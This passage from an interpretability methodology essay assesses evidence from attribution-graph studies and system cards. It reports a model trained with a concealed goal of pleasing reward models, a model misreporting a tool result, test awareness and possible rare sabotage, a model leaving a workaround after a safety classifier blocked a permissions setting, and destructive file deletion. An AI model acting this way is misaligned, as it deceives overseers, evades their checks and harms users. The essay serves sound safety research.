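These are good arguments against applying one strict standard to every study, and the proposed table requires almost nothing of exploratory studies. They are weaker as a defense of claims about general behavior or safety. If the basic concepts are still uncertain, an explanation built on them is more likely to be wrong, so it should be tested more before anyone relies on it. The objection does apply to exact thresholds. Thresholds such as a replacement score of 0.5 depend on today's transcoders, and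 researchers who have to reach one may tune their graphs to it.

### A model with a hidden goal

The same model is the best test of the method for safety work, because researchers deliberately gave it a hidden goal. Its training texts described a fictional Oxford study that listed biases in reward models. Further training rewarded it for acting on some of these biases but not others, and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also became more likely to act on the biases left out of this training, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. It kept this aim secret when asked.

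Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature that was active almost exclusively on text about the fictional study or its biases. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a chat with an assistant, and the feature was active on all of them. Without the chat format, it was active on only one. Five related features were active on 19 to 100 percent of the chats and at most 3 percent of the unformatted texts. The researchers conclude that training had tied the goal to the assistant character.

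They traced three biased answers, one of them the chocolate soup. In the other two graphs, the bias features combined with features for the topic, poetry or law, to promote the behavior, and inhibiting the bias features had a large effect:

| Behavior | Was the model trained to do it? | Before inhibition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rhyme about the poem it has just written | no | about 48% | about 12% |
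| Urge the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | no | 42% | 6% |
| Urge the user to vote after the same question | yes | 56% | 0% |

The first row gives probabilities, and the other two give shares of 50 sampled answers.

This is strong evidence that the hidden goal influences these answers. If the 100 chats were a random sample of short exchanges, the feature would be active on at least 97 percent of such exchanges, but an active feature doesn't necessarily affect the answer. The inhibition results fall short of the proposed standard for explaining one output, mainly because Lindsey and colleagues describe no comparison with random, unrelated features. They also used only one prompt per behavior.

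The researchers also knew about the goal before they looked, and a real auditor wouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues write that they might "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that finding nothing would give only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance they had missed the problem.

The size of the update depends on the detection rate. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model is dangerous before the audit, and $d$ the probability that the audit finds the problem if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing,

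$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + 1 - \pi}$$

If $\pi$ is 10 percent, an audit that finds no problems lowers it to 7.7 percent if the audit catches a quarter of problems, 5.3 percent if it catches half, and 1.1 percent if it catches 90 percent.

Nobody has measured the detection rate $d$ for attribution graphs on realistic problems. Researchers could estimate it by planting hidden goals in test models and giving those models, mixed with others that have no hidden goal, to analysts who don't know the goals. If the analysts found the goal in all 29 models that had one, researchers could be 95 percent confident that $d$ is at least 90 percent. That estimate would apply only to planted goals, which may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

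### How system cards of 2026 use single transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes an attribution graph of a single episode. The model called a tool to solve a math problem. The tool returned 492, but the model reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was lying.

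The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and it attended more to that result than to the tool's output. But features for deception became active after the model wrote the wrong report. A second method also produced a description of the model at that point as about to complete a deceptive response. Anthropic concludes that the earlier calculation caused the substitution and that the model afterwards recognized the substitution as misleading.

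The account is plausible and specific, but it falls short of the proposed standard for explaining one output. Anthropic reports no intervention, random control or coverage score for this graph. The conclusion also rules out intentional deception, but one graph with an unknown amount of error can't establish that. Researchers could test the account by suppressing features in two separate experiments. If the account is right, the model should report 492 without the early "ends in 91" feature, and should still report 491 without the deception features.

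In another investigation, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a different language, using a copy of the model trained to describe the original's activations in words. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, and more often than other languages. The comparison with other languages is a useful control, and five examples are enough to suggest that the model guesses a user's native language early. They don't show how often this happens or, without an intervention, that the guess causes the switch.

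The external testers of Opus 4.6 were more explicit about what they couldn't rule out. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research in three working days of testing, but warned that the model might sabotage only very rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught. When shown two conversations, Opus 4.6 correctly identified which one was the test 80 percent of the time. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model often said it was being tested. Apollo asked readers not to treat the result as evidence either way.

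Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, relies more heavily on internal analysis. During training, researchers monitored sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. They flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set, used Claude to group and filter them, and read the most concerning ones themselves. This is a good way to find hypotheses, and it has a stated selection rule, which most case studies lack. But a flag alone is weak evidence. Each feature flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, so 20 independent features would together flag about 18 percent.

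The episodes show how hard it is to interpret a flag. In one, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active, but the verbal descriptions of its activations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the model represented getting around a check without representing it as wrong. That may be right, but the episode alone can't rule out that one of the two methods was mistaken. Anthropic warns that the verbal descriptions may include invented details.

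The same document also describes a stronger study, in which researchers took real transcripts where an earlier version of Mythos Preview did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before that action. They then let the model continue while they strengthened or weakened particular internal representations. Strengthening representations of positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and strengthening those of negative emotions made them less likely. Features for rule-breaking encouraged the action in some contexts, but in others they made the model more cautious or led it to refuse. An investigator who sees such a feature active in one transcript therefore can't tell from that alone whether it caused the behavior or held it back.

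This study comes closest to the standard for describing a general behavior because it applies interventions across many transcripts. But every transcript came from an episode that ended badly, so the results can show what makes a destructive action more likely in such situations, not how often those situations occur.

### A reporting checklist

Any published case study, whatever its use, should include:

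- Prompts tried: every prompt and wording that the researchers traced, and how many gave unreadable graphs.
- Selection rule: how they chose the published prompt and the output token to explain, and whether they set the rule before seeing any graphs.
- Scores: replacement and completeness scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the published diagram, with the number of active features per token.
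- Fixed intervention rules: the layer, the strengths and the predictions, all written down before the first experiment.
- Null results: interventions that failed, scores for random and shuffled controls, and rival groupings that passed the same tests.
- Data released: the graph files, feature examples, labels and raw outputs of every intervention. For a closed model such as Claude, these are the only parts of the study that outsiders can check.
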